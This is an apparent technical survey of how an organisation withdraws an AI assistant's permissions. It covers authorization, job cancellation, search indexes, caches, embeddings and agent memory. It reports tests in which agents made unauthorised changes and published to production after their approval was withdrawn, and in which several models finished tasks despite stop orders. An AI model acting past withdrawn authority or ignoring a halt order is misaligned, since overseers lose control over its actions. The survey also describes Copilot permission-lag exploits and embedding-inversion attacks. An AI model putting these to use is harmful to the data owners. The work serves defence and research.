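| Binding | The documents, destination and operation match what the approver agreed to | The export service |
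| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the workflow that the job belongs to | The scheduler |

On Monday the export passes every check except the one on the grant, so the service refuses it. The service would allow the export if an employee with their own authority had separately approved it.

All five parts have to come from the same justification. Suppose the following happens to a support ticket:

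1. A manager gives approval 3 for a change while the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for the change at version 8, then withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

A careless service checks whether any approval is in force and finds approval 3. It then checks whether any approval matches the current version and finds approval 4. Both facts are genuine and current, so the service makes the change, although nobody has a valid approval for changing version 8. The error lies in the order of the logic:

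```
wrong:  for every part, some justification is valid
right:  some justification is valid for every part
```

The remedy is to label each fact with the justification it belongs to and reject any approval that mixes facts from different justifications. When Santos-Grueiro removed this rule from a test system, the system accepted the mixed approval. So far the error has appeared only in cases built to demonstrate it.

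The permission check and the change it allows must form one indivisible step, or a withdrawal could come between them. A database can do this by locking the relevant records while it checks and writes. This is harder when the permission server and the export service are separate, because neither can lock the other's records. In that case, the permission server issues a short-lived reservation that works once, for one exact change. The export service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

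If the company withdraws permission just after the server issues a reservation, the reservation still works. Making reservations expire quickly limits this risk, but slow programs may then miss the deadline. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, sixteen workers sharing a single program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use their reservations, and almost none met a limit of 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program and they were all changing different records, more than 95% met the limit.

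An export of 400 documents takes too long to treat as a single step. The company cannot undo a transfer once the auditor's server has received the document, so the service needs to check access before sending each one. If it checks only at 11:00 and the copying takes ten minutes, all 400 documents will be sent even if access is withdrawn at 11:01.

### Approvals that covered too much or lasted too long

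Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, OpenClaw let an approval to run a command in one directory apply in another, and Cursor asked users to approve a command without showing all of it.

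In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In the flaw most like the export, a queued action ran even though the operator had tightened the rules while it waited. OpenClaw now checks the rules when it delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which leaves a smaller gap between delivery and execution.

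The 17 advisories show that asking a person for approval is not enough if the software keeps a poor record of what the person approved. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, so the advisories do not show how common these flaws are in other products.

### Whether agents stop when they learn of a withdrawal

The company could also tell the assistant that it has withdrawn the permission. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change.

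| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused the others.

The first column partly reflects the design, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But the agents often missed those too. Sonnet made unauthorised changes in nine of the 14 cases and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never did.

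Notices worked much better, but they have to arrive before the model sends the change. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. A warning can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, where models could only proceed or abort, GPT went ahead in four of 215 cases marked invalid but also aborted all 54 harmless ones.

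Older models responded less well to orders to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) ordered agents to halt during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. Software that ended the agent's loop when it detected the order stopped the agent in all 120 runs, across six models.

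Notifying the assistant is therefore worthwhile, since it may save wasted work and let the assistant find a permitted alternative, but the company should not count on the notice to stop the export. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which users tried and failed to redirect an agent, and only action from outside the conversation ended its behaviour.

### Enforcing the withdrawal at the service

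Santos-Grueiro tested enforcement with OpenHands, software for running coding agents. Each model fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code and tried to publish it. The release instructions named a separately approved staging site to use if the agent lost permission to publish to production. In some runs, the owner withdrew the production approval without telling the agent.

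When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs after approval was withdrawn. With commit-time authorization, they published to production in none, and the service still allowed all 12 publications in runs where approval remained in place. After the service refused them, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence about enforcement.

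All the code that these three models published without permission passed its tests. A company that judges its agents only by whether they finish tasks would have counted those runs as successes. The official scoring program for a set of customer-service tasks also checked only the final state of the database, so it gave full marks for changes made after the customer had withdrawn permission.

Enforcement adds little delay. Finding a complete justification took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler permission check, and less than one millisecond in total on average. The whole process, including the reservation and the change itself, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

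Santos-Grueiro says the guarantee does not cover information the assistant has already disclosed. Refusing the export, for example, does nothing about documents the assistant emailed to the auditor last week. The guarantee also does not cover changes that bypass the check, which could happen if the assistant can copy files directly to the auditor's server without using the export service.

The method also cannot enforce a condition that the company forgot to write down. If the policy doesn't list the auditor's contract as a premise, the export can go ahead after the contract ends. A premise that is too broad can block a legitimate export. For example, if the approval depends on the version of the whole folder, an employee who corrects a typo at 10:00 will block the export.

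### Jobs already under way

It is usually best to cancel a job that hasn't started. At 09:00 the company can delete the 11:00 export from the scheduler and rely on the 11:00 check to stop any copy it missed. Some software does part of this automatically. According to Oracle's *What happens to processes scheduled by a user*, recurring jobs stop running when the user who submitted them becomes inactive, and someone else should schedule a replacement if the work is still necessary. That rule would not stop the export, because the assistant's account is still active and has lost only one permission.

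Cancelling a running job is less reliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks with small programs and found that in all of them an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In most, this happened when the action was running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. Temporal, a system built for long jobs, delivers a cancellation only to tasks that regularly report that they are still running, so a task that didn't report finished its work anyway.

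Pausing makes sense when the company needs time to decide, for instance while it checks whether the auditor is still entitled to the documents. But a pause may not stop everything the agent is doing. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval, and in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. When Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in one of them, LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause took effect, while none of the 331 in later steps did. LangGraph also restarted the paused step from the beginning when it resumed, so an action that came before the pause could happen twice. Khan prevented these failures by sending every action through a separate gate, which added about a millisecond to each write.

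A stop should also withdraw any open approval requests, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends. Otherwise an employee could find a request from 08:50 in their inbox at 10:30 and approve it without knowing that access had been withdrawn.

Letting a job finish under the old permission is sometimes the safest choice. A half-finished payroll run may do more harm than a complete one. Software can also allow this without anyone deciding to. Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* explains that a change to someone's permissions on a table takes effect at their next request, but a change to many server-wide permissions applies only to new connections, so a program that stays connected can keep the old ones. If the company lets a job finish, it should set a deadline and prevent the job from taking on new work. The export is a poor candidate for this because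 each further document goes to someone who perhaps should not have it.

The company can also try to undo what the job has done. Database designers developed a method for this called a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts for agents. A saga divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with a second step that reverses it. If the export creates a shared folder, gives the auditor access and emails a link, the company can remove the access and delete the folder, but it cannot unsend the email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether the company can reverse them, and requires explicit permission for those it cannot.

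Undoing a job also requires permission, which the assistant may no longer have. An employee or a separate program then has to undo the job, using a record of every completed step. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that measured how well a system could reverse an agent's actions after the agent's authority had lapsed.

If the export had started at 08:55 instead, the company should stop it before it sends the next document and have an employee delete the copies from the auditor's server. The service's log would show which documents had already been sent, so the company could ask the auditor to delete any other copies of them.

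## Removing documents from search indexes and caches

By 09:05 on Monday the company has cancelled the assistant's token and the 11:00 export, but the assistant can still search the client folder because the search index uses its own copy of the folder's permissions. If the index last ran its daily refresh at 08:00, the assistant will keep this access until 08:00 on Tuesday.

### From the folder to the answer

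In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the route from a stored document to an AI system's answer. Suppose document 212 is a contract. An old permission can survive at almost every step:

1. A connector, a program that fetches documents from another system, copies the contract into the index, along with the list of who may read it. The folder and the index now have separate lists, and editing one does not change the other.
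2. The indexing software cuts the contract into perhaps 30 passages and gives each a permission label. A later change has to reach all 30.
3. The software computes an embedding for each passage. The embedding itself says nothing about permissions, so anyone who copies it out of the index leaves the label behind.
4. When a question arrives, the search service finds the closest passages and compares their labels with the account making the request. The labels may be a day old. The account may also be the wrong one, because agents often search with their own credentials and not those of the user they are serving, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent*. If the assistant can call the employees' search tool, and that tool uses its own account, the assistant gets the employees' results.
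5. The software puts the passages into the model's context, where they usually stay for the rest of the conversation.
6. The system delivers the answer and saves it in a transcript, and perhaps in a cache.

### Filtering a search by permission

A search engine ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who may read them. Arceo and Narsing tested this with 300 invented documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams. When one team searched for another team's documents, 98 to 100% of searches returned at least one forbidden passage without a permission filter, and none did with one. Prompts designed to trick the system failed to get past the filter because it runs outside the language model.

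The simplest filter runs after the search, discarding any of the closest passages that the assistant isn't allowed to read. This is safe, but it can leave almost nothing. Arceo and Narsing tested a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed, and measured how many of the five best permitted passages it found. It found all of them in an index of 100 passages, but only 10% in an index of 1,000 and 0.2% in an index of 50,000, because other teams' passages filled nearly all the results.

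The software can compensate by examining more candidates, but this takes longer. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) multiply the number of candidates by an inflation factor, which is the number of passages in the index divided by the number the searcher may read. They also fitted a formula for search time on one test setup:

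```
time = 0.0821 × log2(passages in index) + 0.1159 × candidates + 2.311
```

In an index of a million passages, examining 100 candidates takes 15.5 units of time. If the searcher may read only one passage in ten, the search has to examine 1,000 candidates and takes about 120 units, nearly eight times as long. Withdrawing someone's access to a folder reduces the share of passages they may read, so their later searches become slower.

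Some databases can apply the filter before or during the search, so that forbidden passages never become candidates. In Arceo and Narsing's test, this added 5.5 milliseconds to a search of about 284 milliseconds, and they report that it missed nothing, whatever the size of the index. But many indexes search by following links between each passage and its nearest neighbours, and a filter can cut the path to a permitted passage. Han and colleagues report that ACORN, which filters while following the links, found 94 to 97% of the right passages in its full version and under 40% in a version that uses less computation.

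A company can avoid most filtering by building a separate index for each group, but it then has to store every shared passage several times. In experiments for *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single index. HoneyBee copies only some passages into overlapping indexes. It used 1.4 times as much storage as a single index with a filter and answered up to six times as fast.

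VEDA, a newer design by Han and colleagues, first groups passages that exactly the same roles are allowed to read. It then copies some groups and merges others until it reaches a storage limit. With 10% extra storage, it was on average 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee on three datasets. The advantage disappears for searchers who have access to most of the data, and the researchers used a single filtered index for those with access to more than 80%.

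These gains in speed do not shorten the delay after a withdrawal. VEDA does not filter results from an index that should contain only permitted passages, so if the company withdraws the folder from the assistant's role, the assistant can still find its passages until the software removes them from that role's index. Han and colleagues expect such changes to affect only part of the layout, but they leave efficient updating after revocations to future work.

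### Asking the source again

All of these designs rely on permissions stored in the index. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a protocol that checks permission again before retrieved text reaches the model. For the client folder, the index might return ten passages. The software would check with the folder service whether the assistant may read each one, and discard any passage if the service denied access or did not respond.

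The second check should add little delay. In Arceo and Narsing's test, a request to the server that confirmed the searcher's identity took about 14 milliseconds, while a commercial model took three to seven seconds to answer. The folder service must use current permissions, and Google's Zanzibar lets an application require this. The second check can only remove passages, so if an employee gains access to a folder at 09:00, the old labels will still hide it from them until the next refresh.

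A system can use current information about the searcher but old information about the document. Arceo and Narsing's software looks up the searcher's current teams and roles, but treats a document's label as fixed after indexing. Removing the assistant from the client team would therefore take effect at its next search, but removing it from the folder's ACL would not.

Keeping passages, embeddings and permissions in one database also avoids the delay, because a single transaction updates them all. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated this with 50,000 documents. With separate stores, the data was inconsistent for an average of 3.5 milliseconds after a change, and a simulated filter bug exposed another customer's data in 0.2% of queries. Neither problem occurred with one database. But the client folder belongs to a separate service, so the database would still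 need an update when access is withdrawn.

| Design | Speed | Missed results | When a withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during the search | About 5.5 ms slower in Arceo and Narsing's test | Few or many, depending on the index | When the labels refresh |
| Filter after the search | Up to 3 ms slower, or much more if the search examines extra candidates | Nearly all in a large index, unless the search examines extra candidates | When the labels refresh |
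| Separate indexes | Fastest for searchers who may read little of the data | Few | When the passages leave the group's index |
| Ask the source again | One more network request, perhaps 14 ms | Passages that old labels wrongly hide | At the next search |

The best choice for the client folder is to filter during the search and then check the few remaining passages against the current permissions at the source. At 09:01 the folder's passages would still pass the filter because their labels are old, but the second check would block them.

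### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral document

A company that buys its assistant has to accept the provider's delays. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, uses connectors to search outside systems. According to Microsoft's connector documentation as of April 2026, permission changes could take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. The connector updated permissions only during a full crawl, when it rereads the whole source, and not during an incremental crawl, which looks for recent changes.

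That restriction no longer holds in general. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), a product roadmap entry, announced more frequent permission updates for general release in July 2026, and Microsoft marked the feature as launched on 20 October. The entry gives no new interval, so a company should still allow 24 hours until it has timed a change on its own connector. If a withdrawal is urgent, an administrator can start a full crawl manually.

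Some connectors do not apply the source's permissions. If an administrator has made a connection's contents visible to everyone in the organisation, removing the assistant from the folder's ACL will not change what Copilot finds. Microsoft may also be slow to detect deleted documents, and it advises scheduling crawls less than 14 days apart. Microsoft's *Improved content freshness using Copilot connectors with webhooks-led notifications* (2025) describes a faster method, in which changes at the source trigger a notification, but the method was still in development in July 2026.

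In *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions*, Goldberg of the security company Knostic shows how someone could exploit such a delay. Users who had lost access to a file could no longer open it but could still get Copilot to reveal its contents. Goldberg thought slow synchronisation was the likely cause. Microsoft has since fixed the problem.

The effects of disconnecting a service depend on who disconnects it. The table draws on OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* and Mistral's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?*, which covers its assistant, le Chat.

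| Who disconnects | ChatGPT | le Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Access through that user's connection ends. Chats, saved files and memories remain, and a synced index can keep working for other authorised users. | That user can no longer use the connector. The index remains for everyone else. |
| An administrator | Removing a sync connection may permanently delete the indexed content. Chats, saved files and memories need separate deletion. | Everyone loses access at once, and Mistral schedules the index for permanent deletion. |

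Mistral's page gives no deadline for the deletion. Some of Mistral's connectors, such as those for email and calendars, fetch data only on request and store no copy, so there is no index to delete. For indexed folders, *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* says that le Chat applies updated permissions when someone searches, but that a deleted file may still appear until the next synchronisation.

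OpenAI warns that restricting what an app can do directly may not limit what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. An administrator could block live access to a folder and still leave its contents searchable in the index.

For Monday's withdrawal, an administrator should change the assistant's permission rather than disconnect the folder, because disconnecting it would also remove employees' access.

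### Private code that Copilot could still find

If a document was public when the software copied it, the index has no access restrictions to update. In 2024 the security company Lasso found that Microsoft Copilot could retrieve one of Lasso's private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, even though visitors to the repository's address got a "page not found" error. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, Lasso had mistakenly left the repository public for a short time. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it during that time.

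Lasso then compiled a list of tens of thousands of repositories that had once been public but were now private, and looked for them through Copilot. In February 2025, Lasso (2025) announced that it had extracted more than 20,000 of them. The exposure affected over 16,000 organisations, including IBM, Google, Tencent, PayPal and Microsoft itself. Lasso found more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, and over 100 internal software packages vulnerable to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as an internal one. Lasso sells AI security products, and these figures come from its own count.

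Lasso had notified Microsoft in November 2024. According to TechRadar, Microsoft rated the issue "low severity" and called the caching "acceptable", but by December it had stopped linking to Bing's cached pages in search results. Lasso dates the change to January 2025 and says Microsoft restricted public access to the cache. TechRadar reported that Copilot could still reach the data afterward.

Microsoft had therefore closed only one of the two routes to the copies. GitHub blocked public access to repositories once their owners made them private, but this did not remove what Bing had already copied. Lasso's co-founder advised affected companies to replace or revoke their exposed keys, which works even if the copies remain. The company with the client folder should check whether any of its 400 documents ever had a public link.

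### Stored answers, prompts and chats

The assistant can also repeat what the folder contained without searching the index, for example by using a semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for questions with similar meanings. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these caches are growing in use. A match returns a stored answer in milliseconds, while a miss runs the full model (*Mirage*, 2026). A match also skips retrieval, so nothing checks the permission again unless the designers add a check to the cache itself.

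A separate cache for each user keeps answers from passing between people, but *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) notes that it usually produces fewer matches and so costs more. It also doesn't solve the company's problem, because the assistant could still retrieve its own cached answers from before 09:00. The company can fix this by storing a permission version with each answer and changing the version whenever the assistant gains or loses access, so that answers from before the withdrawal no longer match. Otherwise, they remain available until they reach the operator's time limit, which was seven days in Darapaneni and colleagues' sample policy.

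A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt, so that the provider can reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The cache does not check the folder's permissions, but it does not give documents to someone who lacks them, because a request must already include the text to reuse the calculations. *Mirage* addresses a smaller risk, that an attacker could use response times to work out what other people have sent. The provider decides how long the cache lasts, so the company should ask for a limit in its contract.

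Chat transcripts need more attention because they can contain the retrieved text. Software often sends earlier messages back to the model with each new one, and Arceo and Narsing warn that the software may not check permissions again at each turn. If the assistant retrieved part of the contract at 08:45, it could still quote that part at 10:00 in the same conversation, even though a new search would find nothing. Software can prevent this by checking permissions at every turn and removing passages that the assistant is no longer allowed to use.

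According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, regular and archived chats remain indefinitely unless a user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal obligations, such as a court order. Files saved outside the chat remain until someone deletes them separately.

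Filtering the assistant's answers for copied text is a poor substitute for removing the text from its context. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that prevented the model Qwen3-8B from copying 20 tokens in a row. An attacker who could adapt three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A company that deletes documents' text but keeps their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text, risks having the text reconstructed. Vec2text, a method from 2023, uses one model to guess the original text from its embedding. A second model then revises the guess several times, each time comparing the guess's embedding with the real one.

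Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested Vec2text on newer commercial embeddings in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. They exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The figures for Mistral's embeddings were 31.6% and 18.5%.

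These texts were much shorter than most passages in an index, and many of the health prompts may have followed common patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...". The results therefore don't show that an attacker could recover half of a client's contracts. But even an inexact reconstruction could reveal a name or the subject of a dispute.

To recover text from embeddings, an attacker needs the embeddings and some way to learn how the embedding model works. Every published method reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) requires access to the model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is easy to get when the model is a public service. Some designs resist recovery better. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), attacks failed to recover meaningful wording from embeddings that combined groups of four tokens and included noise.

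Deleting an embedding may not remove it from the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 500 of 5,000 records were deleted from ChromaDB, a database for embeddings. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings could still be extracted from the underlying index. The index tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, had no working delete function. A third system, Weaviate, took up more disk space after the deletion, which suggests that it had kept the embeddings too.

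The researchers then ran a ready-made version of Vec2text on deleted embeddings. They recovered the correct surname from 49.9% of 1,000 synthetic patient records, and 25.5% of the people's names in 98 Wikipedia biographies. The method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until they retrained it on medical text, and even then the recovered text overlapped only modestly with the original. Because retraining can improve the method, a failed attack today is weak evidence that the embeddings are safe to keep.

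Rebuilding the index without the deleted records removes them from the live copy but not from older backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and left nothing their attack could recover. Backups made before the encryption would still contain the unencrypted embeddings. To cover backups, the company would have to encrypt the embeddings from the start, with a separate key for each client, and store the keys elsewhere.

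Employees still use the embeddings, so the company does not need to destroy them on Monday. But it needs to make sure that the assistant can reach the index only through the search service and cannot read the index files or request raw embeddings.

### The order of steps for the 400 documents

The company should block retrieval before it clears any caches. Otherwise, if someone asks a question at 09:02, the system could retrieve the contract again and store a new answer in a just-emptied cache.

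1. Remove the assistant from the folder's ACL. At the same time, add a rule to the search service that refuses the assistant any passage from the folder, whatever the index's labels say. Stop the assistant from using the answer cache for now.
2. End the assistant's open conversations, so that later questions do not bring back text it has already retrieved.
3. Start a full refresh of the index's permissions. This has to follow the ACL change, or the refresh will copy the old permission again. Check that the new labels have reached every passage from all 400 documents.
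4. Remove the assistant's stored answers that drew on the folder. If the cache does not record which documents each answer used, empty it. The assistant can then use the cache again.
5. Delete the assistant's transcripts and saved files that contain text from the folder, or block its access to them if the company has to keep them. Its memory summaries need separate treatment.
6. Find out from the model provider when any cached prompts will expire.
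7. Keep the rule from step 1 after the refresh. It costs little, and it will still work if someone restores an old copy of the index.

If the client had demanded erasure, the company would also have to delete the passages and embeddings for everyone, rebuild the index and deal with the backups. It should delete the documents from the folder first, or the next crawl would copy them back into the index.

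## Deleting what an agent remembers

The assistant can no longer find the client folder through the search index, but it can still read the notes it made before 09:00. The company has to find the notes that draw on the folder and anything the assistant later wrote from them.

### How memories produce more memories

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe the loop that memory software for agents usually follows:

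1. New messages or documents arrive.
2. The software searches the memory for related records.
3. It gives a language model the new material, the records it found and a few recent messages.
4. The model writes new memories, such as a fact, a correction to an older fact or a summary of the session.
5. The software computes an embedding for each new memory and stores both, so that later searches can find it.

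Because of step 2, the model writes new memories partly from old ones. Suppose that on Thursday the assistant read document 212, a contract that ends on 30 June. That evening it summarised the day's work, and on Friday it used the summary to write a profile of the client. If the company deletes only Thursday's record of the contract, the summary and the profile still contain the end date.

In one set of conversations, Ameur and colleagues found that a model had written 967 memories from 2,795 messages. When they planted 35 secrets in the messages, a small model copied 14 of them word for word into a later memory.

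### What remains after deleting the original

Deleting only the original record can have no effect on what an agent remembers. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in chat histories and tested five ways of deleting them. The table shows how many codes they could still extract from an agent that ran on the model Gemma 3 12B and stored conversations as summaries of key facts.

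| What the researchers did | Codes recovered |
|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 21% |
| Deleted the code from the original text only | 21% |
| Deleted it from the original text and wrote new summaries | 0% |
| Deleted it from the original text and the summaries | 0% |
| Replaced it everywhere with a redaction mark | 0% |

The summaries had already left out most of the codes, and deleting the original text changed nothing further, so the second row does not mean that deletion worked for the other 79%.

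The three successful methods had an easier task than many real deletions, because each code was a unique string and software could find every exact copy by searching for it. A fact such as "the client disputes two invoices" can be worded in many ways, and a test that looks for exact matches would miss a paraphrase. The deletion tests also used only 50 chat histories.

To check whether a model might have guessed the secret or known it already, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, ran each test with two otherwise identical agents. One received a secret code and summarised its records, and the researchers then deleted the record containing the code. The other never received the code. When asked directly, the first agent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, gave the deleted code in 136 of 200 cases, and in 128 of 200 in a second set with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. The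 agents that never received the code never produced it.

The summaries in this test joined the records word for word, so the code was certain to survive in them. The overall rate of about two thirds also combines two very different results. In the first set, the agent recovered 136 of the 150 codes that appeared in full in at least one record, but none of the 50 whose parts were in separate records.

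A further experiment showed that models can sometimes combine the parts. The researchers stored the three parts of each code in separate, labelled records, along with the rule for joining them. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99% of cases, although the complete code appeared nowhere in memory. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced the full code, but each remaining part still appeared in at least 66% of replies. Searching an assistant's memory for a client's full account number could therefore find nothing even though the assistant can still work the number out.

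Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring program can miss a leak. When they requested a different answer format from the one the program checked for, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, although about three quarters of the models' replies contained the code.

### Asking the agent to forget

The simplest approach would be to tell the assistant to forget the client. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 long conversations in which invented users make 135 requests to forget something. A user might ask the agent to forget one fact, a whole category such as finances, or everything from a particular month. The researchers also ran each conversation with small talk in place of the requests, so that a system could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

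One study tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. To pass a deletion request, a system had to stop revealing the information, even under five kinds of trick question. It also had to remember unrelated facts and be able to learn similar new ones. The best combination of system and model passed two of 135 requests, and most passed none.

That standard is strict, because one wrong answer out of a dozen or more fails the whole request. On ordinary questions about the forgotten facts, the best memory system, LangMem, behaved correctly 41% of the time. A model with no memory system, which had the whole conversation in its context, reached 54%, but it often denied knowing things that nobody had asked it to forget.

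Most of the systems failed because the request never led to a deletion. One stored the request as another message. SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them, and LightMem makes its changes offline, too late for the request to take effect. A-MEM can rewrite a note but not delete one. LangMem can delete notes during a conversation, but only if someone turns that function on, as the researchers did. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem then deleted too much, including a user's street address that no request had mentioned.

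Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether asking a system in conversation to forget something was enough, so they never called its delete function themselves. Their results are therefore a reason to use the memory software's own controls, not evidence that those controls fail. On Monday an administrator should delete or hide the records directly and disregard any reply from the assistant that it has forgotten the client.

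### Deletion by lineage

To remove the summaries as well, the company needs lineage records for the assistant's memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines a deletion as correct only if every message the model derived from the deleted one is also deleted. It proposes a program between the user and the model that keeps a graph of these derivations.

With such a graph, the company can withdraw the folder from the assistant's memory as follows:

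```
function withdraw(sources):
    block sources from use in any new memory
    affected = every record made from sources,
               directly or through other records
    hide affected
    for each record in affected, oldest first:
        inputs = its permitted inputs, with the replacement
                 for any input that is itself affected
        if inputs is not empty:
            write a replacement from inputs
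    delete or archive affected
```

Suppose the assistant's memory contains three summaries. Document 305 is a letter about unpaid invoices. The assistant is still allowed to read Priya's email and the team calendar.

| Summary | Made from | Text before the withdrawal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Documents 212 and 305 | The contract ends on 30 June, and the client disputes two invoices. | None |
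| B | Document 212 and Priya's email | Priya will meet the client on Thursday about the contract that ends on 30 June. | Priya will meet the client on Thursday. |
| C | Summary B and the team calendar | Priya is meeting the client whose contract ends on 30 June on Thursday, and is away on Friday. | Priya is meeting the client on Thursday and is away on Friday. |

The search for affected records finds A and B because they used documents from the folder, and C because it used B. A has no permitted source, so the software does not replace it. The software writes a new B from Priya's email alone, then a new C from the new B and the calendar. If it rebuilt C first, it would have to use the old B, and the end date would return.

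The software also has to hide the old summaries before it writes new ones. Otherwise, its usual search for related records could put the old B into the model's context, and the model might copy the date again. For the same reason, the company should not ask a model to edit the date out of the old summary. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that follows this order. It hides everything derived from a deleted source, then restores only replacements that have passed a check.

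In AfterDeleteBench, retiring and rebuilding the affected summaries reduced recovery of the deleted code to zero in every setting where it had previously been recoverable. This is the best result the method can achieve, because the researchers' software had a complete record of every summary's sources. Most companies' records will have gaps.

Blocking new memories matters because the assistant may still have the information elsewhere, such as in an open conversation or a saved transcript. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that compared each proposed memory with a protected fingerprint of the deleted code. It stopped the code from returning to memory but did not remove copies already there. It also recognised only exact matches, so it would miss the code if the capitalisation changed. A block based on sources is stronger. The software can refuse to save any memory the model writes while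 its context contains text from the folder or an affected record.

### When the lineage is incomplete

The hard part is deciding which records count as sources of a new memory. A model may receive 30 records and use two of them, and nothing in its output reliably identifies which two. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules. The cautious rule lists everything in the model's context as a source, so the list includes every record that could have influenced the memory. The other rule lists only the records that seem most similar to what the model wrote, which results in less deletion but can miss the source of a small detail.

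The cautious rule can be expensive. If someone deletes a random fraction p of the original messages, and a memory drew on f of them, the chance that the memory survives is about:

```
(1 − p)^f
```

If the company deletes 1% of the messages, a memory made from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one made from 100 has a 37% chance. In Ameur and colleagues' main experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions. It erased 3.8% when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and the agent also answered questions better. Rebuilding restores what the deletion removed, but takes one model call for each affected session or group of messages. A company that expects to withdraw data should therefore have its agents write many small memories instead of a few broad ones.

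The cautious rule also depends on the software tracking everything that reaches the model. *MemShift* (2026) warns that a recorded list of a system's inputs only approximates what a derived memory depends on. For example, if a colleague pasted a paragraph of the contract into a chat, the software would record the colleague's message as the source, not document 212.

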